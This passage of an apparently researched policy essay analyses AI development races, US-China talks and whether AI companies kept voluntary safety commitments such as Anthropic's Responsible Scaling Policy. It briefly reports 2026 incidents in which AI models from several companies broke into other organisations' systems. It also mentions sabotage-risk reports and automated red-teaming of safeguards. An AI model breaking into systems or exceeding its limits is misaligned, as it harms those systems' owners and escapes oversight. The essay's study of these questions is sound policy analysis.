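The model also covers races in which each team knows only its own capability and races in which everyone knows everyone's. In the first case, a team takes more risks if it is weak. In the second, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, so a narrow lead makes the winner less safe. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the strongest team chooses a safety level of 0.6. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake it.

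Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk, as does a higher μ, meaning that skill counts for more and cutting corners for less. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but reduces it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With enmity e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

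In the 2013 model, the leader is less careful when it knows a rival is close behind, which is a problem for anyone who wants AI companies to be more open. UA.News reports that OpenAI, for example, has promised regular figures for how well its models predict text, which OpenAI considers the nearest thing to a model's IQ. But the model's result covers only information about capability. If companies could also see each other's precautions, they might agree on better ones, and the model doesn't include agreements. The 2013 paper also notes that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

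Several assumptions in the 2013 model make a race more likely. It assumes there is only one prize, so a company that comes second gains nothing, except that it may be glad a friendly rival won. Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies may not gain much by being first. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and the race may have no end. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a company down, but guarding an AI model's weights protects the company's lead.

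Other assumptions make the model too optimistic. It assumes that a team loses everything it values in a disaster, while a real company with $50bn to lose would bear only a tenth of the losses from a $500bn accident. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but in 2026 AI models from several competing companies broke into other organisations' systems. The model's percentages are therefore not forecasts, but it does show that a race can make a disaster likely even when every team fears one.

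### Five conditions for cooperation in 2026

Askell and colleagues apply similar reasoning to companies that sell products. In their account, each company cares about its rank in the race. If one spends less on safety and moves faster, its rivals fall behind and have a reason to cut their own safety spending. If they all do so, the ranking may not change, but all the products are more dangerous.

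Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they don't usually compete by skipping safety trials. The authors think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. These pressures are weaker in AI, so the authors think AI companies may need to cooperate on safety while still competing on research. They note that competition often benefits the public, as in a price war, and argue for cooperation only where competition harms outsiders.

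In their version of the two-company game, a company cooperates if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is its payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it alone fails to cooperate and d if neither cooperates. Cooperation becomes more likely if p, a or b rises, or if c or d falls. The authors call these five factors high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside.

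Trust in this sense is p, and in 2026 companies had little evidence to base it on. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its delayed training run or will see the new run begin. But Anthropic had mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the document it filed before selling shares, and the blogger believes the delay was real because lying to investors carries legal risk. A rival might reasonably conclude the same, but independent inspectors inside each company, as Amodei has proposed, would give it better evidence.

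Amodei also hopes to raise p by example. His "race to the top" strategy, as thezvi describes it, is to show that responsible practices are possible and use market-like forces to spread them. This could work well in an assurance game, where one company's restraint makes restraint more attractive to the next. But thezvi objects that Anthropic also races to build more powerful models, which encourages its rivals to do the same. The net effect could be to make those rivals more cautious or less.

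Shared restraint could benefit AI labs financially as well as improve safety. UA.News reports that Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues a slowdown would suit the labs because each more capable model costs far more than the last. If they spent less on the race, they could show investors a clearer path to profit, which would make an agreement easier to reach.

The risk that Anthropic would lose ground to competitors during its six-week delay looks modest, because it had released new models on 9 November and could go on selling them. A longer delay seems to have set it back more. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Altman has also said that slowing down put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. Both men have an interest in making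 their sacrifices sound large, but the risk surely grows with the length of a delay, particularly when competitors are only months apart.

That closeness also raises the advantage of racing while others wait, because a company in third place could be first within a few months. The advantage would be larger still if AI systems could build their own successors with little human help (recursive self-improvement), because a small lead might then grow by itself. Amodei's proposed law would directly reduce this advantage by forbidding companies to use a significantly stronger model to improve later ones for roughly the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which does more to protect it from criticism than to reduce any company's temptation to race.

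The last factor is how bad a general race would be for the companies themselves. The break-ins of 2026 gave them a better idea of how bad it could be. OpenAI now says it would rather go without superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than give up human control to create it. But a company that expects only minor accidents will think it has less to lose from a race. Askell and colleagues think such disagreement can spread, because it makes cautious companies doubt that the others will cooperate, which makes them less willing to go first.

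Together, the five factors favour short delays. A company that spends extra weeks on testing loses little if its rivals don't do the same, and the incidents have given every company some reason to want the testing. A company that delayed for a year would be risking its position on promises from competitors whose conduct it can barely observe.

### Total effort and the least careful developer

How much one company's caution achieves depends on what it is trying to protect. Some benefits depend on the total effort. If five companies publish research on detecting dangerous behaviour in models and a sixth publishes nothing, everyone can still use the research from the five. Other benefits depend mainly on the least careful participant. If all the companies want to stop criminals from getting a model that can disable hospital computers, one badly guarded copy may be enough to defeat their efforts.

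The two kinds of benefit can produce different games. Suppose that a safety measure costs each of two companies 2 units and gives each of them 3 units if both adopt it. If the benefit depends on total effort, one company's measure gives each of them 1.5 units. A company that adopts it alone loses 0.5 while its rival gains 1.5, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the benefit depends on the least careful company, a company that adopts the measure alone loses 2, and its rival gains nothing by free riding. This is an assurance game, in which a company adopts the measure if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is above two thirds.

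This result is more hopeful than the usual account of free riding, but it holds only if the least careful company suffers from its own carelessness.

Most AI accidents lie between the two extremes. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 4.9 per cent. If four of them cut their own risk to 0.1 per cent, the total falls to 1.4 per cent, most of it due to the fifth. The four developers' caution is worthwhile even though the fifth doesn't join them. If the fifth had a 10 per cent risk, the same efforts by the other four would reduce the total only from 13.5 to 10.4 per cent, and it would make more sense to concentrate on reducing the fifth's risk.

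### Who has to take part

A delay that covers only the leading companies can work for a while. Suppose they reach a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks, seven months before anyone else. If they hold it back for three months, banks and hospitals get three more months to repair their software, and no other company needs to agree. If they hold it back for a year, the followers will have the ability for the last five months, unless the leaders' delay has slowed them down too. A longer delay therefore requires more companies to take part.

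Followers matter sooner if they release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. The developer cannot recall the weights once they are public, and users can remove the safeguards. Amodei wants new rules to apply only to companies whose models are at or near the frontier, but UA.News notes that he has not said where the boundary lies. If the rules exclude open-weight developers who are a few months behind, any delay would be useful only for those few months.

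Some of these followers are Chinese, and their government encourages open release. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries and presents open models as a way for poorer countries to avoid dependence on expensive Western ones. To restrict open models, China would have to give up part of its foreign policy.

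### "If we stop, others will not"

American politicians often use China as a reason not to slow down at all. In September, the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would lose the country its competitive edge, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The argument rests on four premises:

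1. Chinese developers would carry on if American developers slowed down.
2. They would catch up before the slowdown had achieved its purpose.
3. The result would be worse than the danger that the slowdown was meant to reduce.
4. Nothing the United States did would change their behaviour.

Comments from Chinese officials and experts give the first premise a good deal of support. After Amodei's September essay, The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quoted Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia as saying China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reported that Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum that "Development is paramount". At the same event, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for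 AI strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace rather than powerful people with vested interests.

Much of this is a rejection of American terms. Amodei had appealed for Chinese cooperation while also calling for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes a Global Times editorial that called his essay a "Cold War playbook". It also quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States was restricting China's computing power. Her question is fair because, in terms of the games, a plan to keep China permanently behind removes most of China's payoff from joint restraint.

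The same Chinese sources take some of the risks seriously. Gao would accept restrictions on systems that can exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, and Gong called for compulsory incident reporting. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that the country's standards authority and internet regulator have warned that AI may go beyond human control. An agreement about particular dangers therefore remains possible, although none of this is an offer to slow down.

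The second premise, that China would catch up in time, depends on how far behind it is now. In a passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that the research organisation Epoch AI found an average lag of about seven months. The article suggests adding about two months, because Epoch counts from public release and American companies often keep their best models internal for months. Anthropic's six-week delay uses up less than a quarter of even a six-month lead.

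Chinese progress also depends partly on American progress. Developers can train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a practice called distillation, and later entrants can buy training data more cheaply or copy methods that others have shown to work. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese labs. That alone should put the American labs roughly 13 months ahead, but distillation closes about half of that gap. If American companies held back their new models for six months, Chinese companies would go six months without new American models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

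This reasoning is strongest for delays in release. If American companies kept improving their models internally, a delay would protect the public from the released product but would not slow the growth in capability. ChinaTalk's author expects actual limits on computing power or automated research to erase a sizable part of the American lead, though probably not all of it. The estimates are rough, since nobody outside the Chinese labs knows how much those labs rely on distillation. China's Commerce Ministry has called American accusations of malicious distillation groundless and said the technique is common.

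American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences work, the American lead should grow, but Chinese developers would then be relying mostly on their own work, so an American slowdown would do less to slow them. The United States therefore cannot count fully on both a larger lead and a slowdown that also slows China.

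Some Americans want a larger lead before they consider slowing down. Zilan Qian of GovAI, a research organisation, asked people in Washington how large it should be, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many fears about China come from confusing resources with results. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but lacks the advanced chips to turn it into computing power. Of the Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87% were still there in 2025. Unless those who want a larger lead say how large it should be, no evidence about how far China lags could satisfy them.

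The case for including China is stronger if safety work might take a long time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that reducing the risk to a very low level would require many years of slowdown. No estimate of the American lead comes close to that. If he is right, the United States can make useful delays on its own without losing its lead, but it cannot slow down for long enough to make AI safe unless China does too.

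The third premise, that a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger avoided, often goes unexamined. If a Chinese model might cause a catastrophic accident, an American model developed just as hastily adds a second risk without removing the first. Racing makes sense only if being ahead lets the United States prevent or withstand Chinese accidents, or if a Chinese lead would itself be a disaster. Amodei takes the latter view, writing that such a lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He may be right, given what an authoritarian government could do with a decisive advantage. But Armstrong and colleagues call this aversion to a rival's lead enmity, and in their model more of it makes every team less careful. With two teams, μ = 1 and no information about capability, increasing enmity (e) from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50 per cent.

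### Talks between the United States and China

The remaining premise is that the United States cannot influence China's behaviour. The two governments did reach some agreements in 2026. In statements after their September summit in Washington, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents, with another exchange due in November. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

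Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives the main result in its title, and China's state news agency said Xi had urged joint work to keep AI under human control. But Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting there on the AI dialogue, and the dialogue's status was unclear in December. Nothing the two governments have announced limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

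Beijing can also cite American statements as proof that the United States will not stop. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, and he had said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". A Chinese official who believes him can make the same argument against slowing down as Speaker Johnson. Each government's refusal to slow down then confirms the other's expectation, which is how two players in an assurance game end up racing.

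The incident channel is a modest first step toward changing those expectations. Gong said that the two countries first need to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. If they agreed and then reported honestly, each would learn something about the other's reliability without giving up any capability. A limit on development would be harder to enforce. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the Hong Kong discussion, warned that even the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits.

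Proposals for a larger bargain differ over how to win China's agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second, so the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. Lifland would have the United States pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without falling behind. Such a pause risks part of the American lead, but it doesn't depend on China stopping first. Its opponents would have to show that the lead is too short even to find out how China would respond.

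## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety commitments?

A company can encourage its rivals to hold back by promising to hold back itself. This works only if the rivals expect the promise to last, which they can best judge from what happened to earlier promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for preventing catastrophes, has the longest record. It was the first policy of its kind from an AI company when Anthropic published it in September 2023, and Anthropic had issued nine versions by July 2026.

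### A promise to pause, with an exception

The early versions consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place before going further. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for instance, protects against people with fairly modest skills who want a model's help with chemical or biological weapons. It includes tighter security and classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

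Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. If the company couldn't provide the required safeguards in time, it would pause.

Anthropic's promise had an exception from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund that GovAI published as the authors' own view, describes how the exception grew. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards whenever another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

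After that change, Anthropic's promise no longer applied if even one competitor was careless. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct them.

### What Anthropic did under the early versions

Anthropic did meet the first expensive requirement when it activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, although it wasn't sure its models were dangerous enough to need them. In its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says the policy made it develop better classifiers and the safeguards came at a reasonable cost.

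There were also some small breaches. Anthropic (2026) lists those it found in the first year on its policy page. It finished one set of tests three days late, ran some tests without standard techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and designed the tests in one area without the safety margin its policy described. It judged that none of this made its models significantly less safe. Publishing the list was to its credit, since outsiders would probably never have learned of the breaches. But Anthropic dealt with the late tests partly by allowing itself six months between rounds of testing instead of three.

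Later revisions also made some promises easier to keep. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3 and had to meet that level's security requirement, it narrowed the requirement to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model. It argued, perhaps correctly, that people seeking weapons were more likely to trick a public model into helping them than to obtain a stolen one.

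The clearest example concerns AI that does AI research. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to prepare a detailed safety case once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, as it had promised at an earlier launch. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one and removed the duty to prepare the case.

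### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". This version also drops the company's general promise to pause.

The two lists differ most for AI that could dramatically speed up research. Anthropic plans to fund ambitious security projects, keep central records of all critical development work, examine its models' behaviour systematically and get better at finding ways around its own safeguards. For the industry, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody, including hackers backed by powerful states and the developer's own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Unlike the recommendation, the plan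 doesn't specify a result to achieve, so a company could complete all the work in it and still have an unsafe model.

Anthropic added new forms of reporting to make up for the weaker promises. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security and other safety work. Anthropic will publicly grade its progress on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. In a Risk Report every three to six months, it explains how dangerous its models are, including some used only internally, and why it thinks their benefits justify the risk. If the justification depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

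Outside experts have to review a Risk Report only if it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research, and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's executives, board or Trust decide whether it has removed that much. In April 2026, the Trust gained the power to request a review at other times.

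Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite. First, tests of dangerous abilities gave ambiguous results. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not use those tests to rule out danger, but passing them did not prove that the models were dangerous. Second, the American government showed little interest in safety rules. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest security standards alone. The research organisation RAND considers SL5, its strictest standard for protecting model weights, "currently not possible" and thinks meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies.

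These reasons rely on the collective framing. Anthropic argues that if it paused while careless rivals carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. But it acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore withdrew its promise because it expected competition to force it to break the promise eventually, not because competition had already done so.

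The argument is strongest against an open-ended pause. A six-week delay, such as the one Anthropic began in November, does not let the least careful company dominate the industry. Anthropic could have promised to pause for up to two months whenever its safeguards fell short, while remaining free to resume afterward. Williams and Freund suggest other unconditional promises that would require little sacrifice, such as a minimum budget for the roadmap's safety goals or a rule that the board must approve the release of very capable models.

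### When would Anthropic have to delay?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the terms of Version 3.0's appendix on competitors. The appendix requires a delay in two situations. The first involves a highly capable model that Anthropic has built or is about to build, and the second involves one it has already built.

In the first case, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second case, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. The table shows how the rules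 apply if Anthropic's safeguards are not good enough.

| Does Anthropic have a highly capable model? | What it knows about competitors | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| No, and it isn't about to build one | Anything | No |
| Yes, or it is about to build one | None will have one soon | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
| Yes | Some have one, and all of them are careful | Yes, until it matches them |
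| Yes, or it is about to build one | Some have one, and at least one is careless | No |
| Yes, or it is about to build one | It can't tell | No |

A third clause applies when a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but not necessarily to delay.

In the first situation, any delay could last only about as long as Anthropic's lead, and the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second is a promise suited to an assurance game, but Anthropic requires strong evidence of restraint by every relevant rival. That is a higher standard than in the simple two-company game, where restraint made sense once a company thought its rival more likely than not to join in.

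The last row of the table shows the biggest change from the old policy. Suppose Anthropic has three competitors with highly capable models and thinks each has a 90 per cent chance of being careful. There is then a 73 per cent chance that all three are careful and a 27 per cent chance that at least one is careless. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if a competitor was careless, and a 27 per cent chance of that would hardly have been enough. Under the current version, it has to raise them only if it has strong evidence that all three are careful, and 73 per cent is hardly enough. The same beliefs that would have kept strict safeguards in force under the old policy therefore require no delay under the current one. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline, from starting high and possibly going lower to starting low and possibly going higher. The difference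 is greatest when a company knows little about its rivals, which is generally the case for AI companies.

Anthropic made explicit in April 2026 that it can still delay when the appendix doesn't require it. It now says it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases if that would make its models safer. This leaves the company free to be careful, but gives rivals nothing definite to rely on.

### A threshold reached in November 2026

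Whether a model is highly capable depends on Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which the company has defined three times. In February 2026 the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured against the pace of 2018 to 2024. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI's abilities, not researchers' productivity.

Under the July definition, a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would meet the threshold. A doubling of the rate of AI progress would also meet it, if automation was plausibly a large part of the cause and further acceleration seemed likely. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, for an 81-fold gain.

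The July revision also excluded from the threshold a case that had caused internal debate, in which AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would be without them, but other obstacles keep the overall pace steady. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend would not necessarily lead to further acceleration, and acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR assessed models as of 15 July, a week after that revision. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The case was close, according to Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from the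 figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July. However, thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that it "looks like" Anthropic had already crossed it.

On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, in a document filed for its sale of shares. Zinner reports that the company based the decision on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. It did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, to have met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

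The declaration somewhat supports one argument for the rewrite. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, and others at Anthropic argued that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit crossing a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Anthropic did admit it once the consequences were milder. But the company may equally have done so because investors can sue a company that misleads them about a known risk. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages, and the wording changed with each filing. On 2 November the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and eight days later it said it had.

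The declaration probably doesn't require a delay under the appendix. Even if Anthropic is about to build a highly capable model, the appendix requires a delay only if the company also has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, or strong evidence that all such rivals are careful. Anthropic can't easily get clear evidence that no rival is close while competitors keep their best models internal. Strong evidence that those rivals are careful is hard to imagine after a year in which models from several companies broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic nonetheless delayed its next training run, although it had withdrawn its promise to pause earlier in 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that it had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

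### Was the old promise a real constraint?

Karnofsky concedes that abandoning the implied promise to pause is "the biggest change" in version 3.0. Williams and Freund report him arguing that even the ASL-3 safeguards took great effort to develop, that higher security standards are not yet possible, and that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". If he is right, the old policy would eventually have forced Anthropic to choose between falling behind and using the policy's exception. Using the exception would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

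Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more positively. They think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. They value the Risk Reports, especially the information about models the public can't use, and point out that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

That doubt is close to the critics' case. If informed observers did not expect Anthropic to keep the promise when it became expensive, the promise did little to restrain the company when restraint mattered most. The rules for changing the policy also made the promise easy to withdraw. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic has to publish the new version no later than the day it takes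 effect, so the public may get no warning. Requiring six months' notice would have made the promise harder to drop when it became inconvenient.

The blogger at Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's newer promises. Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to end the November delay. Its 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones exempts safety research, and the company itself decides what counts as safety research. Outside evaluators could check how it makes that distinction, which would answer the complaint better than another assurance from Anthropic.

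The policy did constrain the company to some extent. Its pause clause gave staff a deadline for building classifiers, since the company would have had to stop without them. But a promise can set a useful deadline for achievable work and still be too weak to stop a company from building a model that it can't make safe.

Dropping the promise may also matter outside Anthropic. A company that paused would have shown the world that it thought the danger was serious. Williams and Freund doubt that publishing a report that admits to a high risk, while deciding to proceed, would have the same effect. They also fear that other developers will follow Anthropic in weakening their promises without copying its new reports. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, so it has reason to take the risk of imitation seriously. thezvi objects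 to leading by example on more basic grounds. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so a race to match them would not be enough.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Both companies have also made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allows itself to lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with comparable dangerous abilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more careful than the other developer.

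These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old exception, because they don't allow OpenAI to become as careless as a careless rival. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. If several companies had the same clause, each could also lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, three companies score 8, and a newcomer releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 3. All three could drop to 4 without breaking their commitments, as long as they believed the newcomer had already done most of the damage.

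Google DeepMind's condition is broader. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework describes the safety of frontier AI as a global public good and recommends certain safeguards for the whole industry. Whether the company adopts them may depend on whether other developers do. Anthropic took a similar position a year later, but it also listed situations in which it must delay. A rival could learn little from Google DeepMind's clause about how the company would respond if the rival showed restraint.

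OpenAI followed its framework when it slowed work on Astra in August 2026. But the slowdown lasted only weeks, so it did not test whether OpenAI would follow the framework if doing so meant falling a year behind.

### Promises made to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. These included testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

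*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero in that study means that the researchers found no public evidence of security measures. The company may still have them, and it has good reason to keep the details from anyone who might steal its model weights. Other scores may be too high, because a company can publish an excellent testing policy and then skip the tests. The study is therefore better evidence about openness than about safety. Its results still matter for cooperation, since a rival can't match or trust a precaution it can't see.

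Sixteen developers, including Anthropic, made more demanding promises at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Anthropic's current policy is hard to reconcile with the last promise, because it allows the company to proceed when the risk from AI is high, provided the company explains why and obtains the necessary approvals.

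According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic and 11 other companies had published frameworks by early 2026. At least four of the original 16 had therefore not done so, two years after promising to. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in industries where accidents can kill. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Companies generally did not quantify the risk they would accept or specify the level of capability at which they would stop development. A framework that does neither is easy to comply with, because almost no decision would clearly violate it.

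Broader ratings have also been poor. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, published grades from a panel of independent experts for eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while the other five received some form of D. No company did better than a D for its plans to control AI that might threaten humanity's survival. The panel relied on public information and companies' answers to a survey, so companies that explained themselves well had an advantage. Poor communication is less likely to explain the low grades for controlling very powerful AI, since no developer has shown that it knows how to control such systems.

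### Which promises lasted?

The cost of a promise does more to explain its fate than the identity of the company that made it.

| Promise | Cost when it came due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Low | Twelve companies did, but several Seoul signatories did not |
| Publish regular Risk Reports (Anthropic) | Low | Kept so far, with redactions |
| Use ASL-3 safeguards (Anthropic) | Moderate | Kept, after Anthropic narrowed the security standard |
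| Slow a model with possible critical hacking abilities (OpenAI) | Several weeks' delay | Kept |
| Pause if safeguards are inadequate (Anthropic) | Possibly a lost place at the frontier | Withdrawn before it came due |
| Protect weights against powerful states (Anthropic) | Very high, and perhaps impossible alone | Became a recommendation to the industry |

Companies were especially likely to keep promises they had nearly fulfilled already. By 2 April 2026, less than six weeks after publishing its first roadmap, Anthropic had completed two of its goals. It had launched its ambitious security projects, which is much easier than finishing them, and written an internal report on data retention. A third goal was more demanding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system to find ways around its protections against chemical and biological weapons.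 The system had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such weaknesses. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that this would work, but announced success in October, nearly three months early. A voluntary goal can therefore encourage difficult work, at least when the work also improves a company's products.

Visibility also helps, but companies control much of what outsiders can see. Anthropic gave METR access to private data and staff for its November review, but kept the right to remove confidential information from what METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the company "redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that revealing what drives the acceleration would help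 other developers go faster. His concern is reasonable, but it means that competition limits how much a careful company will let the public verify.

Publishing a safety framework has also become less voluntary, because California, New York and the European Union have begun to require it. A company can no longer drop that promise as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. No comparable law requires a company to keep a promise to stop. Evidence from 2026 suggests that leading developers will accept delays of several weeks without such a law, whether or not they have promised to. For much longer delays, a company deciding whether to hold back can rely only on its rivals' promises, which those rivals can revise as soon as the promises become hard to keep.

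## When has industry self-regulation worked?

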